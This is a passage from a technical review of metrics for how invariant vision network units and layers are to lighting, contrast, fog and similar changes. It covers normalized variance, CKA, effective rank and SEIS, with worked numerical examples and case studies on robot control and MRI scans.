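A related score doesn't require exact image pairs. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) introduced it for changes of viewpoint. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues, 2021) also used it for real changes of lighting, with photographs of household objects taken by a robotic arm under five lighting conditions. For each unit, they find the category that activates it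 most, then average the unit's activation, scaled from 0 to 1, over that category's images under each condition. The invariance score is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest averages. For example, if the averages under three lighting conditions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

Sakai and colleagues combine the invariance coefficient with a selectivity score, (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average activation on its preferred category and b is its average on the others. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, selectivity is 0.6, and with an invariance coefficient of 0.8 the combined score is √(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.69. A unit with constant output has a selectivity of 0, so its combined score is also 0. This corrects for the invariance coefficient, which does not penalize constant output. However, averaging can hide changes. If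 a lamp raises a unit's activation on half of the cups and lowers it equally on the other half, the average for cups stays the same.

### Normalized variance

Quiroga and colleagues arrange a unit's activations in a table like the one for the example, with one row for each image and one column for each version of it. The original is one of the versions. They then compute three quantities:

- The *transformation variance* is the variance within each row, averaged over the rows. It measures how much the unit changes when the image stays the same but the environmental factor varies.
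- The *sample variance* is the variance within each column, averaged over the columns. It measures how much the unit changes between images under the same conditions.
- The *normalized variance* is the transformation variance divided by the sample variance.

In the example, the row variances are 0.08, 0.045 and 0.00125, and average 0.042. The column variances are 0.13 and 0.0325, and average 0.081. The normalized variance is 0.042/0.081, or about 0.52, so dimming an image causes roughly half as much variance in this unit as switching to a different image.

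A value of 0 means full invariance. Below 1, the content of the image affects the unit more than the factor does, and above 1, the factor affects it more. A value near 1 can also mean that the images already differ in the factor. For example, if a set of street photographs includes both bright and dark ones, part of the sample variance comes from lighting.

(Quiroga and colleagues suggest that one can use standard deviations instead of variances for numerical stability, with no difference in interpretation. The numbers do change, however: the example would give 0.65. A reported value therefore needs to specify the version.)

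Dividing by the sample variance gives a better score to units that respond differently to different images. A dead unit, which gives the same output for every input, would score 0/0, so Quiroga and colleagues assign it a value of 1 to keep it from counting as invariant. If the sample variance is zero but the transformation variance isn't, they assign infinity. This can happen with handwritten digits centered on a black background, because units that cover the image border receive only black until a shift moves the digit into their area.

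The main weakness of normalized variance is that it depends on which images are in the table. If we remove image 3, the unit's response to dimming is unchanged, but the two remaining images are much more alike. The sample variance falls to 0.0125, the transformation variance rises to 0.0625, and the normalized variance rises from 0.52 to 5. The invariance coefficient stays at 0.67. A normalized variance computed on varied photographs is therefore not comparable with one computed on photographs of similar streets.

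### Distances, a statistical test and feature maps

Variance works best when a unit's activations cluster around one typical value. A unit that responds only to certain categories may instead have one cluster near zero and another much higher. For such units, Quiroga and colleagues define a *normalized distance*, which replaces the variance of each row and column with the average distance between its values. The example unit scores 0.54 when distance is measured as the absolute difference. Using squared differences would give the variance again, multiplied by a constant.

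Pairwise comparison lets one choose a distance that suits the data, but it requires a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. Quiroga and colleagues only compare images within the same batch, so their result is an approximation.

They also tried ANOVA, a statistical test of whether several groups have the same average. Each column of the table is a group, and a unit counts as invariant unless the test finds a difference. In the example, the column averages are 0.5 and 0.25. The test statistic, F, is 1.15, far below the 7.71 needed at the usual 5 percent level, so the unit counts as invariant. If 300 images showed the same pattern, F would be about 170 and the unit would no longer count as invariant. This happens because the test measures how sure we can be that an effect exists, and with enough images even a tiny effect becomes certain.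 In their experiments, the test classified nearly every unit as not invariant, so they don't consider it very useful.

Convolutional layers need one more step because each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map. Quiroga and colleagues average the transformation variance over all positions in the map, average the sample variance the same way, and then divide the first average by the second.

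The order of averaging and dividing matters. Suppose one position in the middle of the map has a transformation variance of 0.01 and a sample variance of 0.02, while one at the border has 0.001 and 0.00001. Their ratios are 0.5 and 100, which average about 50. Dividing the average transformation variance by the average sample variance gives 0.55, because the border position hardly varies and so has little weight.

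### Which score to use

| Score | Question it answers | Suitable when | Example unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | Does the unit still detect its feature after the change? | Only the presence of the feature matters | 50, 75 or 100, depending on the threshold |
| Invariance coefficient | How similar is the response on images that activate the unit? | Activations are never negative and there is one well-defined change | 0.67 |
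| Normalized variance | Does the factor affect the unit more or less than image content does? | The factor has many levels, and all comparisons use the same images | 0.52 |

The invariance coefficient is the only one of these scores linked to accuracy, because ablation ties its threshold to the network's performance. It counts only the images on which the unit contributes to that performance. This is an advantage when studying whether invariance explains robustness. However, the ablation has to be repeated for every new network, and it requires access to the units and a task with known answers.

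Normalized variance is more convenient for a factor with many levels, such as fog at ten densities, because all ten fit into one table. It also works with any type of unit. The computer can update the variances as images come in, while an exact firing threshold requires storing a unit's activations on all images and sorting them.

The scores also treat a constant offset differently. If we add 1 to every activation of the example unit, the normalized variance stays at 0.52, but the invariance coefficient rises from 0.67 to 0.92. The next layer can cancel such an offset by adjusting its own constant term, so the offset doesn't affect what the network can do. The coefficient is therefore meaningful only if zero means the feature is absent, which is a reasonable assumption for units that replace negative values with zero.

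The firing rate is still useful for finding out whether a network has *any* units that reliably detect their feature when the image changes. Reporting the result at several thresholds, not only 1 percent, shows how much it depends on the threshold.

### Tests of normalized variance

Quiroga and colleagues tested their score on a small convolutional network, using the MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They rotated, scaled or shifted the images, using 25 versions of each transformation, and averaged the scores of all units in each layer.

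To test whether the score responds to real differences in invariance, they trained networks on different strengths of the same change, then measured them all at the strongest. Networks trained on stronger changes should be more invariant, and they had lower normalized variance. Most of the difference appeared in the last, fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from the whole previous layer.

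The firing-rate score didn't show this pattern, and often indicated that the networks trained on changed images were less invariant. But Quiroga and colleagues tested a modified version of the score. To save memory, they estimated each unit's threshold from a normal distribution instead of sorting its activations. As printed, their formula gives a threshold that only 1 percent of activations fall below, so a unit would fire on about 99 percent of images. Their local firing rate also averages over all images, while Goodfellow and colleagues used only the images that activate the unit most.

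Another of their results suggests that errors in the estimated thresholds affected the scores. The score differed between convolutional layers and the nonlinear step that follows them. In this network that step always turns a larger input into a larger output, so it can't change which images are in a unit's top 1 percent, and exact thresholds would have given equal scores. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the original score.

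Normalized variance was stable across random initializations. Quiroga and colleagues trained 30 copies of each network from different random weights, and the layer averages followed nearly the same curve in all of them. They also ran a statistical test on the full distributions, but they read a high p-value as a sign of difference, the reverse of the usual interpretation, so the small spread of the averages is better evidence of stability. Untrained networks also resembled one another, but with a different curve. During training, the curve settled after the first one or two passes through the data.

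The curve varied with the dataset and the type of transformation. A network's scores for rotated digits don't predict its scores for shifted digits or rotated photographs. Quiroga and colleagues conclude that networks may encode different invariances in different ways.

The score needs a moderate amount of data. Scores computed from a table of 24 images by 24 versions differed by at most 10.6 percent from those computed from a reference table of 2,304 by 2,304. With a table of about 385 by 385, the difference was at most 1.5 percent.

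### From rotations to lighting

None of these tests involved lighting. Rotating, scaling and shifting move the content of an image, while dimming changes the pixel values without moving anything. Anyone who uses normalized variance for lighting should repeat the basic checks with changes in brightness or contrast: whether the score improves when training includes the change, whether it is stable across initializations, and how many images it needs.

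The range of lighting must also be chosen with care, because brightness has no natural full range like the 360 degrees of rotation. If the example unit's activation is proportional to the brightness of the image, dimming to 50 percent gives a normalized variance of 0.52, but dimming to 90 percent gives only 0.014.

Preprocessing can remove a change to an image before the image reaches the network. Jang and colleagues, for example, standardized their input images before the first layer. If standardization gives every image the same mean and standard deviation, a dimmed image becomes identical to the original, apart from rounding. The preprocessing then makes every unit look perfectly invariant to dimming.

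An older measure, designed for contrast, comes from *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner, 2018). The study showed eight networks the same photographs at eleven contrast levels and counted how often the most active filter at each position in a layer stayed the same when the contrast changed. If lower contrast halves all activations in a layer, this share stays at 1, while the invariance coefficient would drop to 0.67. Uniformly weaker responses therefore don't affect the measure, and they might not affect a readout either. The study compared only contrast levels at which the network made the same prediction, so the results don't cover cases in which contrast changed the prediction.

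In four of the networks, the share was lowest in the layer just before the first pooling step and highest in the fifth layer, the last one Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner examined. In Inception-V3, the two values were 0.61 and 0.98. These four networks also kept most of their accuracy down to 40 percent contrast, while the other four lost accuracy quickly. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner suggested that the layer before the pooling step absorbs the variation in contrast, so that it doesn't reach later layers. A layer that changes a lot may therefore make later layers invariant, which is a reason to score several layers.

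*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) argues that any score based on a fixed list of changes misses much of what a unit tolerates. Its method starts from an image that strongly activates a unit and searches for images that differ from it as much as possible while keeping the activation close to its original value. The paper applies this method to 77 output units of a ResNet50, each representing one object category. The resulting images lowered the activation by 34 percent on average, although their pixel values were further from the starting image than those of two ordinary photographs typically are from each other. Rotating, shifting or scaling the starting image produced smaller pixel differences, but the strongest of these changes lowered the activation much more.

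When Tausani and colleagues searched for large differences in pixel values, the resulting images differed mainly in luminance and contrast. This suggests that the output units tolerate some large changes in lighting. But changing the overall brightness is also one of the easiest ways to alter every pixel at once, so the search was likely to find such changes. The search also looks for the most favorable case, so a unit that tolerates one specially chosen change in brightness may still respond poorly to a street at dusk. Researchers can use the search to identify factors to test, but they still need a fixed series of images to measure how well a unit tolerates each one.

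Even a complete set of unit scores may not explain a difference in robustness. In 2019, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner trained networks further on images of varied contrast. ResNet50's accuracy at 5 percent contrast rose from 7 to 71 percent, although its weights before and after this training were more than 99.9 percent correlated. They compared the activity of individual filters on images that the network classified correctly and incorrectly, and found that the first few layers seemed to matter most, but that no filter, layer or combination of the two explained the improvement. The improvement may come from small changes spread over many units, which are hard to detect one unit at a time.

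## Scoring a whole layer and comparing layers

The readout receives all of a layer's activations, so its prediction depends on how the whole representation moves when the image changes. A layer score reduces this movement, over many units and images, to one number, which always loses some information. A layer can get a perfect score even when the predictions fail, or a very poor score even when they all stay correct.

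An example with two units and three street photographs shows this. Suppose again that the readout outputs "road" if the first activation is larger and "car" if the second is, and that it labels all three original images correctly.

| Change to the layer | Image A | Image B | Image C | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 6) | road, road, car |
| Halve every activation | (2.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 3) | road, road, car |
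| Add (0, 5) to every image | (5, 6) | (3, 7) | (1, 11) | car, car, car |
| Move only image B | (5, 1) | (60, 2) | (1, 6) | road, road, car |

### Euclidean distance and its scale

The Euclidean distance between two representations is the square root of the summed squared differences between their activations. When every activation halves, image A's representation moves by 2.55, B's by 1.80 and C's by 3.04, an average of 2.46. This average means little by itself because the scale of a layer's activations is arbitrary, as it is for a single unit. Kvinge and colleagues point out that multiplying the activations by c makes every distance c times as large.

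The *normalized layer distance* removes this arbitrary scale:

D = average of ‖f₁(t(x)) − f₁(x)‖ over the images / M,

where M is the average distance between the representations of different images. In the example, the three distances between images are 2.24, 4.47 and 6.40, so M is 4.37 and D is 2.46/4.37, or 0.56. Halving the activations therefore moves an image a little more than half as far as replacing it with another image would. A value of 0 is full invariance.

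Dividing by M also prevents a layer from scoring well just because it gives all images nearly the same representation. The numerator is small for such a layer, but so is M. Kvinge and colleagues illustrate this with rotated copies of a handwritten 4. The undivided distance between the copies can be the same in two networks, even though one places them well away from other digits and the other mixes them in with other digits.

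Like the normalized variance of a single unit, D depends on the choice of images, so two networks can be compared only on the same images. Published values also differ in the reference point for the distance. Kvinge and colleagues measure from the average of all versions of an image instead of from the original. With only two versions, that average lies halfway between them, which halves the score to 0.28 in the example.

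### Metrics that don't use accuracy

Kvinge and colleagues wanted to measure invariance without inferring it from accuracy or training loss, as most earlier work had done. Their metrics use no labels. Each one averages a distance over a list of changes and a sample of images, and they apply this at three places:

- In convolutional layers, they rotate each feature map of the original image and compare it with the feature map of the rotated image. This measures equivariance.
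- In the layer before the readout, they use a normalized layer distance.
- At the output, they compare the predicted probabilities using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Fifty images were enough for the averages, and they estimated M from 200.

Their results support treating invariance and accuracy as separate properties. On rotated handwritten digits, ordinary convolutional networks and networks with built-in rotation equivariance all exceeded 98 percent accuracy, but the equivariant networks were more invariant as measured by Euclidean distance. On overhead images of ships, networks pretrained on ImageNet were slightly more accurate than networks trained from scratch, but less invariant to rotation in the layer before the readout.

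To check the metrics, Kvinge and colleagues also trained networks with and without rotated images. They write that the networks trained *without* rotations had lower scores, which mean more invariance, yet they treat this as confirming the metrics. Presumably they meant that the networks trained with rotations had lower scores.

The theory behind the metrics assumes changes that form a mathematical group, such as rotations, which can be combined and undone. Fog doesn't meet this assumption because thick fog destroys information, so it can't be undone. The distance formulas still work for any list of changes, so researchers can use them for fog or lighting without relying on the theory.

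### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two representations. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. Halving every activation shortens the vector without changing its direction, so the cosine similarity stays at 1. This measure therefore suits a readout that depends only on ratios between activations, like the one in the example. A readout with a fixed threshold, such as "car if the second activation exceeds 4", would miss the car in image C after halving.

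Cosine similarity also needs a baseline from pairs of different images, and which network seems more invariant can depend on whether we divide similarities or distances by that baseline. Suppose an image and its changed version have a similarity of 0.98 in network P, where different images have an average similarity of 0.5. In network Q, the values are 0.90 and 0.1. Dividing the similarities gives 1.96 for P and 9 for Q, so Q seems more invariant. Dividing the cosine distances gives 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for P and 0.10/0.9 = 0.11 for Q, so P seems more invariant.

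Kvinge and colleagues measured invariance with a ratio of similarities, and were surprised to find that networks with built-in rotation equivariance scored *less* invariant than ordinary ones. Without the division, the order reversed. They suggest that ordinary networks spread different images further apart. Such a spread can strongly affect a ratio of similarities, so it is best to report the change within images and the spread between images separately.

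### Centered kernel alignment

Distances compare each image with its own changed version. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) instead compares how the two sets of representations arrange the images relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks, and it has become one of the most widely used measures for this purpose, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). The linear version takes three steps:

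1. Put the representations of the original images in a matrix X, with one row per image and one column per unit. Put those of the changed images in a matrix Y, in the same order.
2. Subtract from each column its own average. This is the centering.
3. Compute CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals the cosine similarity between two centered tables of inner products for all pairs of images, one table computed from X and the other from Y.

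In the example, the centered rows of X are (2, −2), (0, −1) and (−2, 3), and ‖XᵀX‖² is 460. Halving every activation gives Y = X/2. The numerator is then 460/4 = 115 and the denominator is √460 · √460/4 = 115, so CKA is 1. Adding the vector (0, 5) to every image's activations also gives a CKA of 1, because centering removes the shift and leaves Y = X. But the readout receives the uncentered activations, and it now labels both roads as cars.

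| Change to the layer | Correct predictions | Cosine similarity | Normalized layer distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every activation | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Add (0, 5) to every image | 1 of 3 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Move only image B | 3 of 3 | 0.95 | 4.35 | 0.10 |

Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA, which stays the same when the whole space is rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled, because they wanted to compare networks that start from different random weights. Such networks may learn the same features but store them in different units, and each has a readout that fits its own units. In a test of invariance, however, the *same* readout has to handle both sets of representations. Swapping the two activations of every image is a reflection, so CKA stays at 1, but the swap reverses all three predictions.

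CKA can also be low when nothing is wrong. Moving image B far to the right leaves every prediction correct but reduces CKA to 0.10, because that one image now dominates the inner products. This can also happen with much larger sets of images. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that moved a single image in one of two identical sets of representations and brought CKA almost to zero, although the categories remained just as easy to separate. Davari and colleagues conclude in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023) that CKA can often be changed substantially with little effect on what a network does. A variant of CKA in *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) gives each image its own score, which makes such outliers easier to find.

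*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that intermediate CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so a CKA of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular loss of performance. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared networks trained from different random seeds and tested how well CKA tracks differences in their performance on altered images. The rank correlation was −0.04 for fog, −0.15 for contrast and 0.11 for brightness, and it didn't exceed 0.17 for any of the 16 alterations. The experiment didn't compare clean images with altered ones, but its results are a reason not to treat CKA as a substitute for a performance test.

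### CKA with few images

Another problem arises when a layer has many more units than there are images. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the standard formula then gives high scores even to unrelated random numbers. For two random sets with N images and P units each, their approximation simplifies to

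CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

With 500 images, this value is 0.51 for 512 units and 0.98 for the 32,768 activations of an early convolutional layer. A researcher who plots CKA layer by layer could therefore mistake the larger size of early layers for greater invariance.

A corrected version, debiased CKA, removes this effect. It ranges from −1 to 1, and in Murphy and colleagues' tests it stayed near zero for random matrices of very different widths. They also recommend shuffling the images in one set as a control, so that each row of X is paired with the wrong row of Y. For recordings of brain activity, shuffling barely lowered standard CKA, so most of the apparent similarity did not depend on which image a person was viewing. The same control works for invariance. One can pair each clean street image with a foggy version of a *different* street and measure how far the score drops.

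### Effective rank and collapse

A change to the images can push all representations toward a single line or plane, so that the network can tell images apart in fewer ways. *Effective rank* measures this by estimating how many directions the representations use. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, use a version called RankMe. It starts from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the centered matrix X, which describe how widely the images spread along a set of perpendicular directions. Each value becomes a share of the total, and the score is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

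p_j = σ_j / Σσ_k, effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j log p_j).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Values of 9 and 1 give 1.4, because nearly all the spread lies in one direction.

Effective rank is only a partial check. It would stay the same if the images swapped representations with each other. It also misses uniform shrinkage. If dense fog brought all representations a thousand times closer together without changing their arrangement, both effective rank and CKA would stay the same, although small disturbances could now easily change the predictions. Comparing M for the changed images with M for the originals would reveal the shrinkage.

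### Separating invariance from equivariance

A large distance or a low CKA may mean that a layer has lost information, or only that it now stores the information differently. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, developed two scores to separate these cases. (The name stands for Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores.) Their method compares spatial patterns:

1. Arrange a layer's activations in a table with one row for each position in the feature map and one column for each combination of image and filter. Make one table for the original images and one for the changed images.
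2. Reduce each table to the directions that account for 99 percent of its variance. A direction is a weighted combination of positions.
3. Use canonical correlation analysis, which looks for pairs of directions, one from each table, whose values correlate as strongly as possible.
4. The equivariance score is the average of these correlations ρ_i. The invariance score is the average of ρ_i · |cos(w_i, v_i)|, where w_i and v_i are the paired directions.

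If a car moves from the left of the feature map to the right, a pattern on the left of the original map correlates with a pattern on the right of the changed one. The correlation is high but the directions differ, so equivariance is high and invariance is low. If the information is lost, there is no strong correlation and both scores are low.

As printed, the formula compares w_i and v_i in two different coordinate systems, because step 2 chooses new axes separately for each table. Anyone who implements it should first convert both directions back to positions in the feature map. Otherwise, a pure rearrangement of positions can score as full invariance.

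Lin and colleagues first tested the scores on activations they had transformed themselves, so they knew what the scores should be. Both scores were close to 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for random ones. When they shifted, scaled or rotated the activations, equivariance stayed above 0.85 while invariance dropped sharply.

They tested only geometric changes like these. For a change in lighting, the invariance score would measure whether the layer's spatial patterns stay in place. Halving every activation would leave both scores at 1, so the method couldn't detect uniformly weaker responses. It also assumes a linear relationship between the two sets of activations, which means nonlinear re-encoding can look like lost information.

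### Profiles across depth

Researchers often plot a score against depth because an early layer may absorb a change before it reaches later layers. Lin and colleagues did this for ResNet-18, an image classifier, using small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Equivariance was about 0.95 in early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34 in the deepest layer. Both curves settled within the first ten passes through the training data.

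The shape of the curve depends on the type of network. In ResNet-101, equivariance dropped from 0.94 to 0.51. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, equivariance started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47. The transformer's invariance never went much above 0.06. A rule such as "invariance grows with depth" may therefore hold only for convolutional networks.

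For classification, it is natural to measure at least the layer just before the readout. Segmentation networks require measuring more layers, because they have an encoder that condenses the image and a decoder that expands it into a label for every pixel. Some, such as U-Net, also have skip connections, which copy activations from early layers directly into the decoder. Lin and colleagues found that equivariance first fell and then recovered in a U-Net decoder, which they attribute to these connections. An exactly invariant layer guarantees an unchanged prediction only if all information passes through that layer. In a U-Net, fog can affect the prediction through the skip connections even if it doesn't change the activations in the narrowest layer.

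Layers of different sizes need a common scale. If every activation changes by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 2.3 in a layer with 512 units and 18.1 in one with 32,768. Dividing by M removes this effect of size, but not every effect of dimension, and Kvinge and colleagues caution against comparing networks whose layers have different numbers of units. The safest comparison is between the same layer in two networks with the same architecture. Computing the score on the raw pixels also provides a useful baseline. If CKA between clean and foggy images is already 0.9 for the pixels, a value of 0.9 in a layer doesn't show that the network has reduced the effect of fog.

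Averaging activations over all positions makes a layer's representation smaller but hides movement. If a bus shifts from left to right, the average may not change. That may be acceptable for naming the main object, but not for labeling pixels. An alternative is to compute the cosine similarity at each position and then average the results, as *Align & Invert* (Sfountouris, Daras and Giampouras, 2025) does to compare the features of image patches.

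The order of these steps matters. Suppose one patch keeps the activations (10, 0) while another changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Treating the layer as one long vector gives a cosine similarity of 0.99, because the first patch has much larger activations. Computing the similarity for each patch and then averaging gives 0.5. The average is more useful if the second patch shows a distant pedestrian, because it reflects the change in that patch.

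### Contrast in eight older networks

The 2018 contrast study by Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner is also an early layer-by-layer measurement of invariance to an environmental factor. They used all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and stopped at the fifth convolutional layer because AlexNet has only five. The table gives the share of positions whose most active filter stayed the same when contrast changed.

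| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Kept most accuracy at 40% contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.98 | Yes |
| VGG-19 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 | Yes |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 | Yes |
| VGG-16-3C | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.74 | Yes |
| ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.91 | No |
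| ResNet-101 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.92 | No |
| GoogLeNet | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 | No |
| AlexNet | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | No |

The four networks that tolerated low contrast are the only ones with more than one convolutional layer before the first pooling step. In these networks, the share dipped just before that step, and the dip was clearer when the network was more confident, whether or not its prediction was correct.

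The numbers only weakly support a link between invariance and robustness. ResNet-101 has a share of 0.92 in its fifth layer and VGG-16 only 0.78, yet VGG-16 kept its accuracy better. The fifth layer is also the last convolutional layer of AlexNet but near the start of ResNet-101, so each column compares layers at different relative depths. With only eight networks, some closely related, the number of layers before pooling could also coincide with another difference in design.

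### Robot control under new lighting and textures

Gu and colleagues applied a normalized distance to a network that controls a simulated robot. The network condenses the camera images into a "predictive state" of 32 vectors, from which its readout computes the robot's next movements. During training, a second network, the teacher, supplies targets for the state to predict. They compared three teachers: V-JEPA2, which learned by predicting video; DINOv2, which learned general image features; and VGGT, which learned 3D geometry. The scores therefore describe the robot network after training with each teacher, not the teachers themselves.

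They measured the cosine distance between the states before and after re-rendering a scene with new lighting or table texture, and divided it by the average cosine distance between different scenes. The state moved least with V-JEPA2 as the teacher, both under these two changes and under five kinds of image corruption. V-JEPA2 also gave the highest success rates. The changed scenes come from the LIBERO-Plus tests, which the robot network attempted without further training.

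| Teacher | Success on standard tasks (%) | With changed lighting (%) | With changed background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 91.5 |
| DINOv2 | 98.2 | 88.2 | 44.3 |
| VGGT | 88.8 | 51.7 | 23.4 |
| None | 91.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 |

The comparison between V-JEPA2 and DINOv2 is the most informative, because their success rates on standard tasks are nearly equal. Changing the background lowered the DINOv2 version's success rate by 54 percentage points and the V-JEPA2 version's by only 8. But the choice of teacher affects more than invariance. When Gu and colleagues paired each state with the most similar state from another sample, the robot's movements in the two samples also matched better with V-JEPA2 (0.79) than with DINOv2 (0.70) or VGGT (0.48). The V-JEPA2 version may therefore succeed more often because its state is more useful for planning movements. Gu and colleagues report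 an association and make no causal claim.

In another experiment, they added random noise about as large as the state itself. Success on 1,000 LIBERO-Plus tasks fell by only 6.6 points with V-JEPA2 and by 14.2 points with DINOv2. The readout evidently tolerates large random movements of the state, so the direction in which a new texture moves the state may matter more than the distance.

### Medical scans with artifacts

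Mielcarz and colleagues used CKA and effective rank to study five pretrained networks that turn a 3D brain scan into a vector of 512 to 2,048 numbers. They started with 380 magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of 95 people with brain tumors, with four kinds of imaging sequence per person. They then applied each of seven artifacts at five settings, which produced 13,300 altered scans. Two of the artifacts resemble changes in lighting. A bias field makes brightness vary smoothly across the scan, and a gamma transformation changes contrast.

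3DINO was the most stable network overall. CKA was low for BrainIAC under most artifacts and approached zero under those that alter the scan's spatial frequencies. A stronger bias field lowered CKA in all five networks. The amount of training data didn't determine the ranking. 3DINO learned from about 100,000 scans of many organs, while NeuroVFM learned from 5.24 million scans and was much more sensitive to one type of interference. The networks also differ in architecture, training method and how they rescale brightness before the first layer, so the study can't isolate the cause of 3DINO's stability.

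In many cases CKA fell substantially while effective rank hardly changed. The artifacts had rearranged the scans' representations relative to one another without reducing the number of directions in use. Using effective rank alone would have left most of these failures undetected.

In the same study, NeuroVFM had high CKA under several artifacts, even though a two-dimensional map of its representations showed separate groups for different artifacts. Mielcarz and colleagues explain that an artifact can shift the representations of all scans together without lowering CKA. A readout trained only on clean scans could fail on the shifted representations.

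The bias of standard CKA is also a concern with only 95 scans per comparison. For random data with 768 units, the approximation gives a chance level of 768/(768 + 96), or 0.89. The actual chance level must be far lower, since BrainIAC has 768 units and scored close to zero. The approximation is too high because it assumes that the data spread evenly over all directions, while real representations concentrate in a few. The chance level therefore rises with effective rank, and 3DINO had the highest effective rank of the five models, so part of its lead could come from this bias. Computing debiased CKA or shuffling the scans would test this.

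Mielcarz and colleagues tested whether the same artifacts disrupt a practical task by comparing a separate segmentation network's predictions before and after each change to the scans. They used the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Ghosting, which adds faint copies of the head to the image, lowered the score most, from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest, yet it barely affected the representations of three of the five networks. The segmentation network doesn't use any of those representations, and the Dice score here measures agreement between predictions, not correctness. The comparison shows that sensitivity to an artifact varies between networks, but it doesn't test whether a drop in CKA leads to worse performance.

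### Choosing a layer score

| Score | What it ignores | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized layer distance | The direction of the movement, and whether the readout depends on it | One fixed readout, with the same images for every network |
| Cosine distance, divided by the distance between images | Changes in the overall strength of the response | The readout depends on ratios between activations |
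| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations and scaling that affect all images alike | Checking whether images keep their arrangement; debiased if images are few |
| Effective rank | Which image is where, and uniform shrinkage | Alongside another score, to detect collapse |
| SEIS | Uniform scaling and nonlinear re-encoding | Finding out whether spatial information has moved or disappeared |
| Share of filters that stay most active | The strength of responses and all weaker filters | Contrast or brightness changes in convolutional layers |

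## Divisive normalization in street-scene segmentation

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested whether divisive normalization makes a network's responses more stable by comparing two networks that differed only in that feature. The network with normalization did better in nearly every condition, including fog, night scenes and colored light, and they conclude that this is because it is more invariant. The performance gain is well supported, but the evidence for their explanation is weaker.

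### The formula and its origin

Divisive normalization divides each response by the activity around it:

y_k = z_k / (β_k + Σ_s γ_ks ∗ |z_s|^α_s)^ε_k.

Here z_k is the response in channel k before normalization, and y_k is the response after it. The sum covers all channels s, and the asterisk stands for convolution, so the sum also includes neighboring positions. The weights γ set how strongly each neighbor counts, and the constant β sets how much activity is needed before the division has much effect. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fixed both exponents, α and ε, at 1 because this made training more stable. The formula then reduces to the response divided by a constant plus a weighted sum.

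D. J. Heeger proposed this formula in 1992 for neurons in the visual cortex of cats. A neuron there responds less to its preferred pattern when the neurons around it are very active. As Hernández Cámara (2025) recounts in his doctoral thesis, *Perceptual Alignment in Artificial Vision*, computer vision adopted the idea and then mostly dropped it from standard designs. AlexNet used a related step called local response normalization in 2012, and its designers considered it one of the network's two most important components. The designers of VGG, the next widely used network, didn't find it useful enough to include.

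### How division reduces the effect of contrast

Suppose the weighted sum around a unit equals the unit's own response, so that y = z/(β + z). With β = 0.1, a response of 0.8 becomes 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. If lower contrast halves the response to 0.4, the output is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80, a drop of only 10 percent. With β = 1, the same change lowers the output from 0.44 to 0.29, or by 36 percent. The smaller β is compared with the surrounding activity, the less the output depends on contrast.

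With β = 0, the output in this example would be 1 for every positive input, which would destroy selectivity. A real layer avoids this because many units contribute to each sum. Suppose two units respond with 0.8 and 0.2, and the layer divides each response by 0.1 plus their total. The outputs are 0.73 and 0.18. If both responses halve, the outputs are 0.67 and 0.17. They hardly change, and the first is still four times the second, so the next layer still receives information about which feature is present.

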